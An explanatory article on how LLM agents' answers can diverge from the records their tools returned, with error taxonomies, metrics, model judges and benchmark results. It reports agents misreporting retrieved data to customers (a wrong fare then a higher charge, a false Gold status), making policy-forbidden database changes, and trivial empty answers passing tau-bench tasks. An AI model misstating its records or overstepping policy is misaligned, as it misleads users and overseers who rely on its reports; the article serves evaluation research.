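# When an AI agent's answer does not match the records it retrieved

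## What does it mean for an agent's answer not to match its records?

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model calls software tools and reads what they return, repeating this as needed, then writes an answer. People use such agents to search hotel and flight listings, order databases, legal archives and the web. The answer should follow from the records the tools returned, but sometimes it does not. An agent can retrieve the right records and still recommend a flat in the wrong state, add up a price incorrectly, or leave out the cheapest option. A grounding failure is a final answer that the retrieved records do not support, given what the user asked. This includes an answer that copies the records perfectly but gives the user something they did not ask for.

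### From the request to the answer

The model cannot open a database by itself. Anthropic's developer documentation, *How tool use works*, describes the process. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a schema describing the arguments it accepts. To get data, the model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. The developer's application runs the operation, such as a database query, and sends the output back as a tool result. This cycle, which *Beyond Fluency* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) calls a Reason–Act–Observe loop, repeats until the model stops requesting tools. The model's last piece of text is normally the answer.

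The tool result usually goes into the model's context window, the text the model can read when it produces its next words, along with the user's request and the earlier conversation. An ordinary program would store six rental listings as six objects with typed fields and test each one by executing an instruction. The model has the same listings as text, and unless the developer supplies a tool for the remaining work, the model does it while generating more text.

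The agent first filters the records, keeping only those that meet the user's conditions. The query may do part of this (state = Illinois) and leave the rest to the model. The agent may then do arithmetic, such as multiplying a nightly price by a number of nights, or aggregate many records into a count or an average. Finally, the model writes its answer, copying names, dates and prices from the records. It can make mistakes even when copying. Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, studied a commercial agent that finds flights bookable with airline points, and points out that a model that retypes the whole table at each turn of a conversation could get any field of any row wrong each time.

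### Six rentals in Springfield

In this made-up example, a user asks an agent for two-bedroom rentals in Springfield, Illinois, from 10 to 17 June, for at most $1,000 in total. The agent sends a query and gets six records back.

| Record | Relevant fields | Cost of the stay | Meets the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Illinois, two bedrooms, free all June, $130 a night plus $60 fee | $970 | Yes |
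| B | Missouri, two bedrooms, $110 a night | $770 | No, wrong state |
| C | Illinois, two bedrooms, free only from 12 June | within budget | No, misses two nights |
| D | Illinois, two bedrooms, free 8 to 20 June, $135 a night plus $70 fee | $1,015 | No, $15 too much |
| E | Illinois, two bedrooms, free 5 to 17 June, $120 a night plus $40 fee | $880 | Yes |
| F | Illinois, one bedroom | within budget | No, too small |

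If B, C and F are fine in every respect the table does not mention, each of the four rejected records fails on exactly one point. The guest leaves on the 17th, so the stay is seven nights, and A costs 7 × 130 + 60 = $970. The correct answer is A at $970 and E at $880.

Small errors in this calculation can change which rentals the user hears about. If the agent forgets the fee, D appears to cost $945 and falls under the limit. If it counts eight nights from 10 to 17 June instead of seven, A appears to cost $1,100 and is excluded.

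### The definitions in symbols

Let R be the set of records that the tools returned, here {A, B, C, D, E, F}. The request supplies a test c(r), which equals 1 if record r meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise. A hard constraint is a condition that must hold. For Springfield the test is a product of four smaller tests, each also worth 1 or 0:

c(r) = c_place(r) × c_bedrooms(r) × c_dates(r) × c_cost(r)

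If p(r) is the nightly price and f(r) the fee, then c_cost(r) = 1 exactly when 7p(r) + f(r) ≤ 1,000. Because the parts multiply, one zero sinks the record, however well it does elsewhere. The correct set is

A* = {r ∈ R : c(r) = 1}

which here contains records A and E. (The star distinguishes the set from the record.) Database researchers call this operation a selection, and database software has carried it out reliably for decades.

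A preference, or soft constraint, stays out of c(r), but the agent should still tell the user honestly whether its answer meets it. *ATLAS-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that search for local places, gives the example of a diner who insists on a quiet restaurant and would prefer to pay around ¥60. A noisy restaurant at the right price and a quiet one at ¥80 each meet five of the diner's six requirements. Only the quiet one is acceptable, and only if the agent discloses the higher price.

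Whoever designs the test also has to decide how strict it should be. *VeriTrip* (2026), a benchmark for travel-planning agents, requires lodging to cover the whole trip without gaps, which would exclude C. But its budget rule allows a 10% tolerance, so D, at $1,015, would pass. Here D is excluded because the Springfield user said "at most". Published error rates for agents depend partly on such choices.

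### The types of error

Â is the set of items that the agent reports. A reported item is correct if it is in A*. If it is in R but outside A*, it fails the test, and if it is outside R, the agent invented it. Any item in A* that the agent does not report is an omission. The agent also reports values, some copied from single fields and some computed, and either kind can be wrong. An empty answer when A* is not empty is the extreme case of omission. It should be listed separately because the user responds to it differently, by giving up or raising the budget for no reason.

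| Error | In symbols | In Springfield |
|---|---|---|
| Item that fails the test | r ∈ Â and r ∈ R, but c(r) = 0 | The agent offers D |
| Omitted item | r ∈ A*, but r ∉ Â | The agent offers A and leaves out E |
| Invented item | r ∈ Â, but r ∉ R | The agent offers a seventh rental |
| Wrong field value | reported value ≠ the value in the record's field | "A is $120 a night" |
| Wrong total | reported value ≠ the value computed from the right records | "A costs $910 in all" |
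| False "nothing found" | Â = ∅, but A* ≠ ∅ | "No rentals match your request" |

Most of these have counterparts in published error schemes. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a wrong field value, in which a tool returns a hotel price of $120 and the agent tells the user $90. It also shows part of a run in which an address lookup for a Miami hotel timed out and the agent invented a street address. Invented values of this kind need a separate explanation. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which covers voice agents, groups wrong field values, omitted caveats and faulty arithmetic on tool data together as misrepresenting a tool result.

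Omissions are the hardest of these errors for a user to notice, since every sentence in the answer may be true. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, includes a case in which a search returns five relevant statutes and the model reads only the first. Omissions also appear to be common, at least in small models. In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) had four small models with downloadable weights write answers from supplied tool results, and used other language models to grade them. Of 2,155 faulty answers, 32.7% left out information that the question required, 29.8% added unsupported content, 23.3% mentioned an action that no available tool could perform, and 14.2% contradicted the tool result. Each answer received only one label, so an answer with two faults counts once. Larger models may well fail in different proportions.

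Whether an omission is an error depends on the request. A user who asks for *the* rentals that qualify should get both A and E, but E alone is enough for a user who asks for *a* rental. Both conventions are in use. Hoang gives a turn a score of zero if the number of rows is wrong, reasoning that a traveller never learns of an omitted flight. Zhang and colleagues count a query as a success if the agent returns at least one acceptable place.

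Sometimes "nothing found" is the right answer. If the Springfield budget is lowered to $800, A* is empty, and an agent that still offers E at $880 has reported an item that fails the test. Benchmark designers now include such cases on purpose. In *ATLAS-Bench*, 196 of the 1,200 queries contain hard constraints that conflict. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a travel-planning benchmark, includes 267 provably impossible tasks among its 800 and scores a correct refusal as a success. A search that timed out is a different case, because the agent has no list to filter and cannot conclude from an error message that there are no rentals.

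### True of the record, wrong for the user

People use the word "accuracy" for two different properties. Data faithfulness means that every value the agent reports appears in, or follows from, its tool results. Constraint satisfaction means that every item the agent reports meets the constraints in the request.

Suppose the agent answers: "B is a two-bedroom rental in Springfield, Missouri, at $110 a night, or $770 for the week." A simple measure of faithfulness, which *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) states for finance agents, is the share of an answer's checkable claims that its evidence supports:

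F = supported claims / all checkable claims

Every claim about B has support, so F = 1. But c(B) = 0, and the user has nowhere to stay in Illinois. As Andrew Jordan, chief technology officer of the travel-technology company Travelport, said in an interview reported for Newsweek, "It can't drop you in Philly and say, well, we're close" (Mills, 2026, *Seeking Value*). Conversely, an agent that recommends E for $840, leaving out the fee, has chosen a rental that meets the request but reported a false total.

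An answer can fail a constraint in the request without stating anything false. If an agent lists B, shows its state, and claims nothing more, a checker needs the request as well as the records and the answer to find the fault. One could object that recommending B implies that it meets the request, so every constraint failure is also a false claim. The objection has some force, and some answers do make the false claim outright. "D costs $1,015, which is within your $1,000 limit" repeats two correct numbers but gets the relation between them wrong, which is why *Replayable Financial Agents* warns that matching numbers do not establish support.

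Several evaluation schemes separate the two properties for this reason. *DeepPlanning* (2026), another planning benchmark, has separate rules that all data must come from the tools, that totals must be accurate sums, and that the total must fit the user's budget. An agent that recommends D and correctly prices it at $1,015 obeys the first two and breaks the third. By contrast, an accurately described rental in the wrong state does not clearly fit any of the four error classes of Ivanov and colleagues, because three compare the answer's content with the tool result and the fourth concerns missing tools.

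The two properties also differ when measured. In *ATLAS-Bench*, the model GPT-6-Luna had the best score on both, with 95.6% for factual accuracy and 71.5% for constraint satisfaction. The constraint score gives no credit to a recommendation that rests on distorted evidence or hides an unmet preference, so it penalizes some dishonest answers as well as unsuitable ones. The 24-point gap is therefore not the share of places that the agent described truthfully but should not have recommended. The order of the models is better evidence, because it would be surprising for two models to swap places if both scores measured the same underlying skill. Gemini-3.8-Flash came second on constraint satisfaction with 68.3% but scored only 79.1% on factual accuracy, while GLM-5.3 was more accurate, at 83.7%, but did much worse on constraints, at 56.9%.

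### Faults that begin elsewhere

An answer can also disappoint the user because of something that happened before the agent had any records to read, or outside the agent.

The agent may have sent a badly formed query. If it asks the database for Springfield, Missouri, then R contains no Illinois rentals, and the agent cannot get A or E from R however carefully it reads. Hoang calls the result of a mistranslated filter a "wrong-but-real subset", meaning genuine records, accurately delivered, that answer another question. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, reports a scheme that separates errors in a tool's input from errors in interpreting its output. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes a retrieval gap, where the agent never obtained the evidence, from a utilization gap, where it had the evidence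 and still answered wrongly. Even after a bad query, an answer that presents the Missouri rentals as matches fails c(r), because the records themselves show the wrong state.

The database may be out of date. Suppose someone booked A yesterday and the listing still shows it as free. An agent that recommends A has read its records correctly, but the user will not be able to book it. *RITE* (2026) deals with silent errors like this in online shopping, where a tool returns stale or wrong content in the proper format, with no error message. A faithfulness check compares the answer with the tool results, so it cannot detect these errors. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tell a model judge, a language model that grades another model's work, that wrong tool results "may still be reported faithfully as returned". The judge separately scores whether the evidence was sufficient and whether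 the agent completed the task, and omissions do not lower the faithfulness score.

Finally, the request may be ambiguous. Had the user written only "Springfield", the test c_place would have no clear meaning, and B might have been what they wanted. Mills mentions a business traveller who asks for a trip "within company policy", which doesn't specify whose policy applies. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard*, models faced with a missing detail tend to make up a plausible value instead of asking for it. *EVA-Bench* categorizes failing to clarify separately from misreporting tool results. Given only "Springfield", the agent should ask which state the user means before it searches.

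## How can an answer be checked against the records behind it?

A program can compare the items and values in an answer with the correct ones, or a model judge can read the transcript of the run and give a verdict. A program can also inspect only the database afterwards, to see whether the agent booked or cancelled the right things. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 90 benchmarks and found that most use a single kind of check per task. A single check can miss grounding failures. For example, inspecting the database detects a false statement only if the statement leads to a wrong booking.

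### Counting right items and right values

Exact comparison needs an answer key. For the Springfield request the key is the set A* = {A, E}, with totals of $970 and $880. Suppose the agent overlooks the state of B, forgets the fees, skips E and offers these three rentals:

| Rental | Reported price per night | Reported total | Correct total | In A*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $130 | $910 | $970 | Yes |
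| B | $110 | $770 | $770 | No, wrong state |
| D | $135 | $945 | $1,015 | No, $15 too much |

Precision is the share of reported items that are correct. Recall is the share of correct items that the agent reported. Only A is in both sets, so

precision = |Â ∩ A*| / |Â| = 1/3

recall = |Â ∩ A*| / |A*| = 1/2

Researchers often combine precision and recall in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.4 here. Field accuracy is the share of reported values that are right. All three nightly prices and one of the three totals are right, so field accuracy is 4/6, or 67%.

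B gets full marks for field accuracy even though it is in Missouri, because field accuracy measures data faithfulness. Precision and recall measure constraint satisfaction. An average of all three would hide whether the answer had failed on faithfulness or on constraints. Under Hoang's rule about the number of rows, the whole answer would score zero.

To check an answer against an answer key, someone has to work out the key first. Benchmark designers can do that, but a company with live customers usually has no key. Even with one, a strict comparison can mark a correct answer wrong. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-analysis task in which the agent reported an average price of 400.75. The benchmark marked the answer wrong because the key held 400.7475035663338, though the task had set no rule for rounding.

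Looser matching can accept wrong answers. A benchmark that only searches the answer for the correct string will accept "not refundable" when the correct answer is "refundable". An agent can also pass by listing everything. If it listed all six Springfield rentals, it would have perfect recall, and only its precision of 1/3 would reveal the problem. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes both problems in its checklist for benchmark designers.

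### Totals that appear in no record

Without a key, a checker has to compare the answer with the tool results directly. The obvious method, searching the results for each reported value, can make true statements look unsupported and let false ones pass. The search finds A's nightly price of $130 but not its correct total of $970, because that total is calculated and appears in no record. The false statement "A costs $120 a night" passes because $120 appears in the results as the price of E.

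*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial on AI for electricity networks, defines a faithfulness score for reported numbers. It notes that both invented and rounded numbers lower the score.

More tolerant matching helped only slightly in one test. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) adds approximate and arithmetic matches to a search for identical text, and tests both versions on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked the unsupported content. The additions raised F1 from 0.551 to 0.556. The tolerant version did much better on text written from structured records (0.776) than on summaries (0.341) or answers to questions (0.338). That is encouraging for agents that read listings, but 0.776 overstates the method's accuracy, because F1 runs high wherever faulty answers are common. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random faulty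 answer as more suspect than a random sound one. On structured records it was 0.667, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A checker catches more errors if it compares claims with a structured log. The system in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) keeps a receipt for each tool call, with the number of results and the facts returned. It caught 87.6% of wrong counts, 89.1% of wrong facts, and 91.3% of false claims that nothing exists. Pattern matching caught 45%, 30%, and 25%, respectively. These rates don't show how many sound answers the checker rejects.

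The rule for "nothing found" counts the claim as false if the receipt shows any results. For a user with a budget of $800 in Springfield, no rental qualifies, but the receipt would show six results, so a checker that applied only this rule would reject the right answer. To avoid this, it would have to test each record against the user's constraints, which is the work the agent was supposed to do.

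In *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn the source text into a database, query it for the claims in the answer, and compare the results with its own initial judgment. On text written from structured records, this raised precision from 76.6% to 86.8% but lowered recall from 95.5% to 90.0%, compared with asking the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a direct verdict. The gain is mostly a reduction in false alarms, which are a serious problem with direct verdicts. On answers to questions, only 30.1% of the claims flagged by direct verdict were actual errors, compared with 42.8% when the model also used queries. An agent's tool results are often structured records already, so building the database, which is the error-prone step, should be easier, though this experiment did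 not test that.

Ivanov and colleagues tested how well models detect errors in answers written after a tool call, and found that capable general models were mediocre at it. Without special training, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6 reached F1 scores of about 55 out of 100 on answers that contradicted the tool's result, and between 38 and 58 on answers that left out something the user needed. A small model, Qwen3.5-2B, scored about 93 on both kinds of error after training on the same dataset. When trained instead on RAGTruth, which contains no tool calls, it scored 13 on omissions.

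The high scores may overstate how well a detector would do on an agent's own mistakes. An editing procedure produced many of the faulty answers in both the training and test data, and a detector can learn to recognize patterns left by that procedure. Ivanov and colleagues found that 99% of the answers that offered an impossible action ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like". They rewrote those endings and also corrected a pattern in answer length, but it is hard to say whether other patterns remain.

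### A correct database and a false sentence

Many published results on customer-service agents come from tau-bench, a benchmark from 2024, or its successor tau2-bench. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model. It has a written company policy and tools that read and change a database of airline reservations or shop orders. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reproduces the scoring rule of tau2-bench, which is a product of two tests, each worth 1 or 0:

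reward = (final database = expected database) × (agent communicated every required fact)

The benchmark produces the expected database by replaying the correct actions on a fresh copy. The second factor checks the conversation, but only for required facts, so an agent can add any number of false ones without penalty. In tasks with no required facts, the factor is 1 whatever the agent says. A Springfield search doesn't change the database, so under such a rule the agent could recommend the Missouri rental and get full marks.

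Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, set out to measure how much this scoring misses. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, examines the whole run, including what the agent read, said and did. One of its tests is for data faithfulness. If C_t is the data in the agent's message at step t, and O_≤t is everything the tools have returned up to that step, then

I_df = 1 if C_t ⊆ O_≤t for every t, and 0 otherwise

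Because of the time index, an agent that quotes a price before looking it up fails, even if the lookup later confirms the price. Read literally, the formula would also fail every correctly computed total. But Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 judge each run from the transcript, the policy and the expected outcome of the task, instead of using text matching.

They tested three models as agents in both the airline and retail settings, with four trials per task. The last column below is derived from the two before it.

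| Model | Setting | Data faithfulness | Success rate | Success with no violation | Successes that hid a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
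| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

The data-faithfulness score is all or nothing for each run, so one wrong price in a 23-turn conversation gives a zero. Mistral's 0.45 therefore means the judge found at least one unsupported value in 55% of its airline runs. The share of individual values that were wrong is certainly much lower. All three models date from 2025, so the rates are probably out of date, but the gap in the scoring rule does not depend on the model.

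Some agents left the database exactly as the benchmark expected and received full reward despite misstating the records. Kimi-K2-Thinking moved a customer to the right flight but told him that it left at 5 pm, when the tool had returned 23:00. Mistral-Large-3 gave a customer's original fare as $131 when the record showed $161, quoted $69 for an upgrade, got the customer's consent and charged $209. GPT-5 looked up a customer who claimed to be a Gold member and received the value "regular", but still described her as a Gold member in its note to a human colleague.

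The range of 27 to 78% covers more than misreported records, because a success had to pass six tests to count as sound. The tests checked whether the agent reported data faithfully, obeyed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, followed the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that had failed at least one test. Data errors made up 5.4% of the violations for GPT-5, 17.4% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 28.4% for Mistral-Large-3. Their case counts add up to 37 data errors out of 178 violations, or about a fifth. Most of the other violations concerned policy or execution, such as inventing a cancellation rule or promising a transfer and never making it.

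Those 131 runs also leave out every run that the benchmark had already marked as failed. The data-faithfulness column is a better guide to how often agents misstate what they retrieved, but it depends entirely on the accuracy of GPT-5's judgments.

### How far to trust a model judge

Some judges give one verdict on a whole run, as GPT-5 did on each of Cao's tests. Others produce a groundedness score, the share of supported claims (F, defined earlier). *GSAR* (2026) explains that RAGAS, a popular tool, splits the answer into single statements and has a judge rule on each one. The score treats a wrong total and a wrong postcode as equally serious, and it depends on the judge's verdict on every statement.

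Cao and colleagues checked 150 of their judge's verdicts by hand and confirmed 134, or 89.3%. When they read the 131 airline runs, they confirmed a real violation in 93.8% to 95.2% of them, depending on the model. Some false alarms came from paraphrase, as when the judge treated "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different claims. In one run, it classified an explicit refusal as an approval. In others, it counted a violation against the agent when the simulated customer had cut the conversation short.

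Both checks appear to start from errors that the judge, GPT-5, had flagged. The good figures therefore measure how often flagged errors were real, but not how many wrong values GPT-5 missed. The judge was also given the expected outcome of each task, which a judge in a deployed service would not have.

In a larger study by Pisupati and colleagues, three professional annotators reviewed 1,131 errors that judges had flagged in runs from tau-bench's retail tasks and a coding benchmark. The best judge pointed to a real error about 88% of the time, but explained it correctly only about 65% of the time. Across all the judges, a quarter of the flags were false alarms. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the share of false alarms fell from 41% with little reasoning to 16% with much reasoning. The researchers found no significant sign that judges favoured agents from their own model family. That is mildly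 reassuring about GPT-5 grading GPT-5, although they tested other models.

To find out what a judge misses, someone has to label runs without seeing its verdicts. Im (2026) did this for 120 of 2,160 runs on tau2-bench in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read the transcripts without the policy or the answer key. It repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's score on only 56.2% of runs. The human labels mostly agreed with the benchmark. Im estimates that the judge passed work that people would fail in 39.9% of all runs, and failed work that people would pass in 1.8%. Testing only the judge's consistency would not have revealed these errors.

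Im's sample included 11 runs in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database, such as cancelling a ticket that the policy did not allow it to cancel. GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11. A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of them and wrongly failed 11 of the 55 runs that people considered entirely correct. When Im added the policy document to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but failed 40 of the 55 correct runs. The document made the judge stricter but no better at telling good runs from bad. Im's labels concern the task, the policy and the decision to change data, so they are only indirect evidence about misquoted prices. The results are still a good reason to doubt any judge that nobody has compared with people on the same kind of error.

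Judges let too much through on tau2-bench and flag too much on RAGTruth, probably because the tasks differ. On RAGTruth, the judge compares a short text with its source and looks for unsupported content. On tau2-bench, it reads a long and usually polite conversation and decides whether the agent succeeded. If this explanation is right, a judge that receives the request, the records and the answer, with a narrow question about each value, should be less lenient than one that grades the whole conversation, but it would probably also raise more false alarms.

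People are an imperfect standard too. Im's two annotators had read the same policy, but at first they agreed on whether the agent had complied with it in only 65% of runs. Wrong values can be particularly easy to overlook. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an agent that opened a research abstract reporting an improvement of 2.8% and told the user it was 6.2%. An automatic verifier caught the error, which, according to the paper, even humans are likely to miss.

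Finding the step where a run went wrong is even harder. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.34 out of 100 at telling unsafe runs from safe ones, but 36.07 at naming the faulty step and the exact type of error, even though a guess within three steps of the right one counted. Judges are therefore more useful for estimating how often runs fail than for explaining the failures.

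### Why refusals need a score

An agent that answers nothing makes no false claims, and it passes Cao's data-faithfulness test because an empty message contains no unsupported data. Its precision and the share of its claims that have support are both 0/0. In the original Springfield request, its recall is 0 because it found neither A nor E, so recall does detect the failure. But if the budget is $800, A* is empty and recall is 0/0 too.

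This has distorted scores on the tau-bench benchmark. Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that returned empty responses on its airline tasks, and it passed 38% of them, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing passes these tasks without looking up the ticket or reading the rules.

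A benchmark can avoid this by scoring possible and impossible requests separately. If the user has $1,000 to spend in Springfield, an agent that gives no answer should score zero. With $800, the agent should get credit for saying that no rental qualifies, but only if it retrieved the listings first. The smart-grid tutorial pairs its faithfulness score with a related measure, which is how often the system withholds its numbers and explains why after a check on the tool's output has failed. A system that always withheld its numbers would score perfectly on that measure, so the measure has to be reported with the share of answerable requests that the system answers correctly.

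## How often do agents that search listings return items that break the request?

### TravelPlanner and its early scores

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents could plan a trip from a fixed database of nearly four million records of flights, driving distances, restaurants, attractions and places to stay. For each of 1,225 requests, the agent had to search the database with tools and write a full itinerary for a trip of three, five or seven days. Graduate students had already found a working plan for each request, so all of them could be met.

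A program checked each itinerary. A plan failed the "Within Sandbox" check if it contained information that was not in the database, and failed the "Within Current City" check if it put an activity in a different city from the traveller that day. Six more common-sense checks covered things like repeated restaurants and minimum stays, and another group covered the user's constraints, such as budget, room type and cuisine. A plan passed only if it satisfied every check that applied.

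GPT-4-Turbo, the best of the five models, passed 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests, and the other four passed none. These rates are low partly because an answer must pass every check. An agent that passed each of eight independent checks 90% of the time would pass all eight only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). Results on the individual checks are more informative, especially since Xie and colleagues also tested a version in which the agent was given the necessary records at the start and did not have to search. The ranges below cover easy, medium and hard requests.

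| Check | GPT-4-Turbo searches for itself | GPT-4-Turbo receives the records |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the plan is in the database | 31–37% | 72–79% |
| Activities are in the right city | 67–69% | 81–89% |
| The trip is within budget | 4–10% | 25–37% |

Even when given the records, GPT-4-Turbo included something that was not in the database in more than a fifth of its plans, and 11 to 19% of its plans went to the wrong city. Some of these apparent inventions were mix-ups between real records. In one plan, for example, the model gave the outbound and return flights the same flight number. Agents also kept searching on the wrong dates in a database that covered 2022, got no results, and eventually gave up.

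Some systems now score much higher on TravelPlanner, but others still score low. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* that the large model Kimi-K2.5 scored below 15%, while a 7-billion-parameter model they trained on similar requests rose from 0.1% to 62.8%. Their training rewarded the model for passing the benchmark's own checks, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of listings.

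An agent's design matters as much as its model. In *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-flash passed 15.3% of the time in a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls, and 51.5% with a design called MemP. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) reports 1.5% for GPT-4.1, an older model. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) describes a system that plans transport, lodging, meals and attractions separately, each with only the constraints that concern it. It then tests the combined plan against shared limits such as the budget, and retries if the plan fails. The system scored perfectly on the database and city checks and passed 91.67% of the 180 validation requests, compared with 1.11% for a plain loop.

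These papers used different models and sometimes different sets of requests, so their scores can't be directly ranked against each other. But the perfect scores show that a system can avoid wrong-city items and invented items almost entirely when its designers know the rules in advance and build the checks around them. An assistant for the general public has to work out the rules from each request instead.

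### How ATLAS-Bench scores a recommendation

*ATLAS-Bench*, a more detailed study from October 2026, uses 1,200 requests, 400 in each of three Chinese districts, based on real searches on a map service. Zhang and colleagues at Amap, Alibaba's mapping company, had a language model add requirements to each search, using the attributes and reviews of a place the original user had looked at.

The agent gets the request, the time and the user's location. It can search for places, search reviews, read the reviews of one place, and look for places within a given distance. These tools all read from a fixed copy of the database, so every agent searches the same records. An agent can use up to five rounds of tool calls and recommend up to ten places. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 models in 14 configurations, running three of the models both with and without "thinking", the extra reasoning a model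 writes before it acts.

Three-quarters of the requests combine several constraints. Some constraints are factual, such as parking, and others are matters of experience, such as quietness, which the agent has to judge from reviews. Each constraint is either hard or soft, and 196 requests (16.3% of the total) have conflicting hard constraints.

A model judge looks up the evidence and puts each recommendation into one of three classes. A *qualified* place meets every constraint. An *acceptable* place meets every hard constraint, and the agent discloses any preference that the place does not meet or that the agent could not verify. A place is *unacceptable* if it breaks a hard constraint, if there is no evidence that it meets one, or if the agent hides an unmet preference or distorts the evidence. The judge agreed with human experts on 93% of 201 sampled recommendations.

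The constraint satisfaction rate, or CSR, combines these verdicts with a count of constraints. For each recommendation, let n be the number of constraints in the request, hard and soft, and let m be the number that the evidence shows the place to meet. Let g be 1 if the place is qualified or acceptable and 0 if it is unacceptable. Summing over all recommendations,

CSR = Σ g·m / Σ n

A companion measure, constraint recall, leaves out the verdict and so gives partial credit to unacceptable places:

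CR = Σ m / Σ n

Suppose that the Springfield user, who had four hard constraints, would also like parking, so that n = 5. The agent offers rental A, which has parking, rental E, which does not, and rental D, which has parking but costs $15 too much. If the agent admits that E has no parking, then

CSR = (5 + 4 + 0) / 15 = 60%

CR = (5 + 4 + 4) / 15 = 87%

If the agent doesn't mention the parking, E becomes unacceptable and CSR drops to 5/15, or 33%, even though the agent has offered the same three rentals. A low CSR can therefore come from poor disclosure as well as from offering places that are in the wrong area or closed at the wrong time.

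Success@k is the share of the 1,004 satisfiable requests for which the agent returned at least one qualified or acceptable place. The Springfield answer would count as a success because of A alone. Factual accuracy is the share of all 1,200 answers that pass two tests. A program checks, among other things, that the cited evidence exists and belongs to the place in question, and a model judge looks for false or unsupported claims. One false claim fails the whole answer, so an answer that describes five places has more chances to fail than one that describes a single place.

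### Caution and coverage

The table lists seven of the 14 configurations in order of CSR. The last column shows the average number of places the agent recommended per satisfiable request.

| Model | CSR | CR | Success@k | Factual accuracy | Places per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 71.5% | 84.3% | 67.3% | 95.6% | 1.25 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 68.3% | 85.2% | 76.2% | 79.1% | 1.88 |
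| Claude-5-Sonnet | 62.2% | 78.5% | 80.8% | 77.7% | 1.82 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, thinking | 61.2% | 77.9% | 82.9% | 78.4% | 2.98 |
| GLM-5.3 | 56.9% | 75.1% | 85.3% | 83.7% | 3.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 55.9% | 74.2% | 84.7% | 80.8% | 3.38 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no thinking | 37.3% | 65.8% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 2.24 |

GPT-6-Luna scored highest on CSR and factual accuracy, but it found no acceptable place for almost a third of the requests that had an answer. GLM-5.3 failed to find one for only about 15% of those requests. It recommended more than twice as many places as GPT-6-Luna, and a larger share of them had something wrong.

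CSR does not directly give the share of recommendations that were unacceptable, but the two constraint scores put limits on it. Let U be that share, with each recommendation weighted by the number of constraints in its request. A place cannot meet more constraints than the request contains, so m is never larger than n, and it follows that

CR − CSR ≤ U ≤ 1 − CSR

U is between 13% and 29% for GPT-6-Luna, between 18% and 43% for GLM-5.3, and between 29% and 63% for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B without thinking. These ranges are wide, and they include hidden preferences and distorted evidence as well as broken hard constraints. Such errors are still not rare, since even the model with the highest CSR made an unacceptable recommendation at least one time in eight.

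The two models' results differ partly because of how the metrics score empty answers. An empty answer adds nothing to either sum in CSR, so an agent can raise its CSR by answering only when it is confident. Success@k counts an empty answer to a satisfiable request as a failure. Zhang and colleagues attribute GPT-6-Luna's low coverage to its tendency not to relax soft preferences. Such an agent might tell the diner who hoped to pay ¥60 that nothing matched, instead of offering the quiet restaurant at ¥80.

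Which behaviour is better depends on how the results are used. A person who gets three restaurants with their details can discard the bad one. If an agent books the first place on its own list, no one has the chance to discard a bad result, so GPT-6-Luna's caution is more useful.

The trade-off does not always hold. Claude-5-Sonnet recommended fewer than two places per request and still found an acceptable one 80.8% of the time, with a better CSR than GLM-5.3. Thinking improved both scores in all three models that Zhang and colleagues tested with and without it, raising CSR by six to eight points and Success@k by one to eight. A better agent can evidently find more good places and fewer bad ones. The trade-off appears mainly when comparing strong models with each other.

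### Crowded districts and impossible requests

Results differed a great deal between the three districts. The scores below are averages over all 14 configurations.

| District | Places in the database | Constraints per request | CSR | Success@k | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
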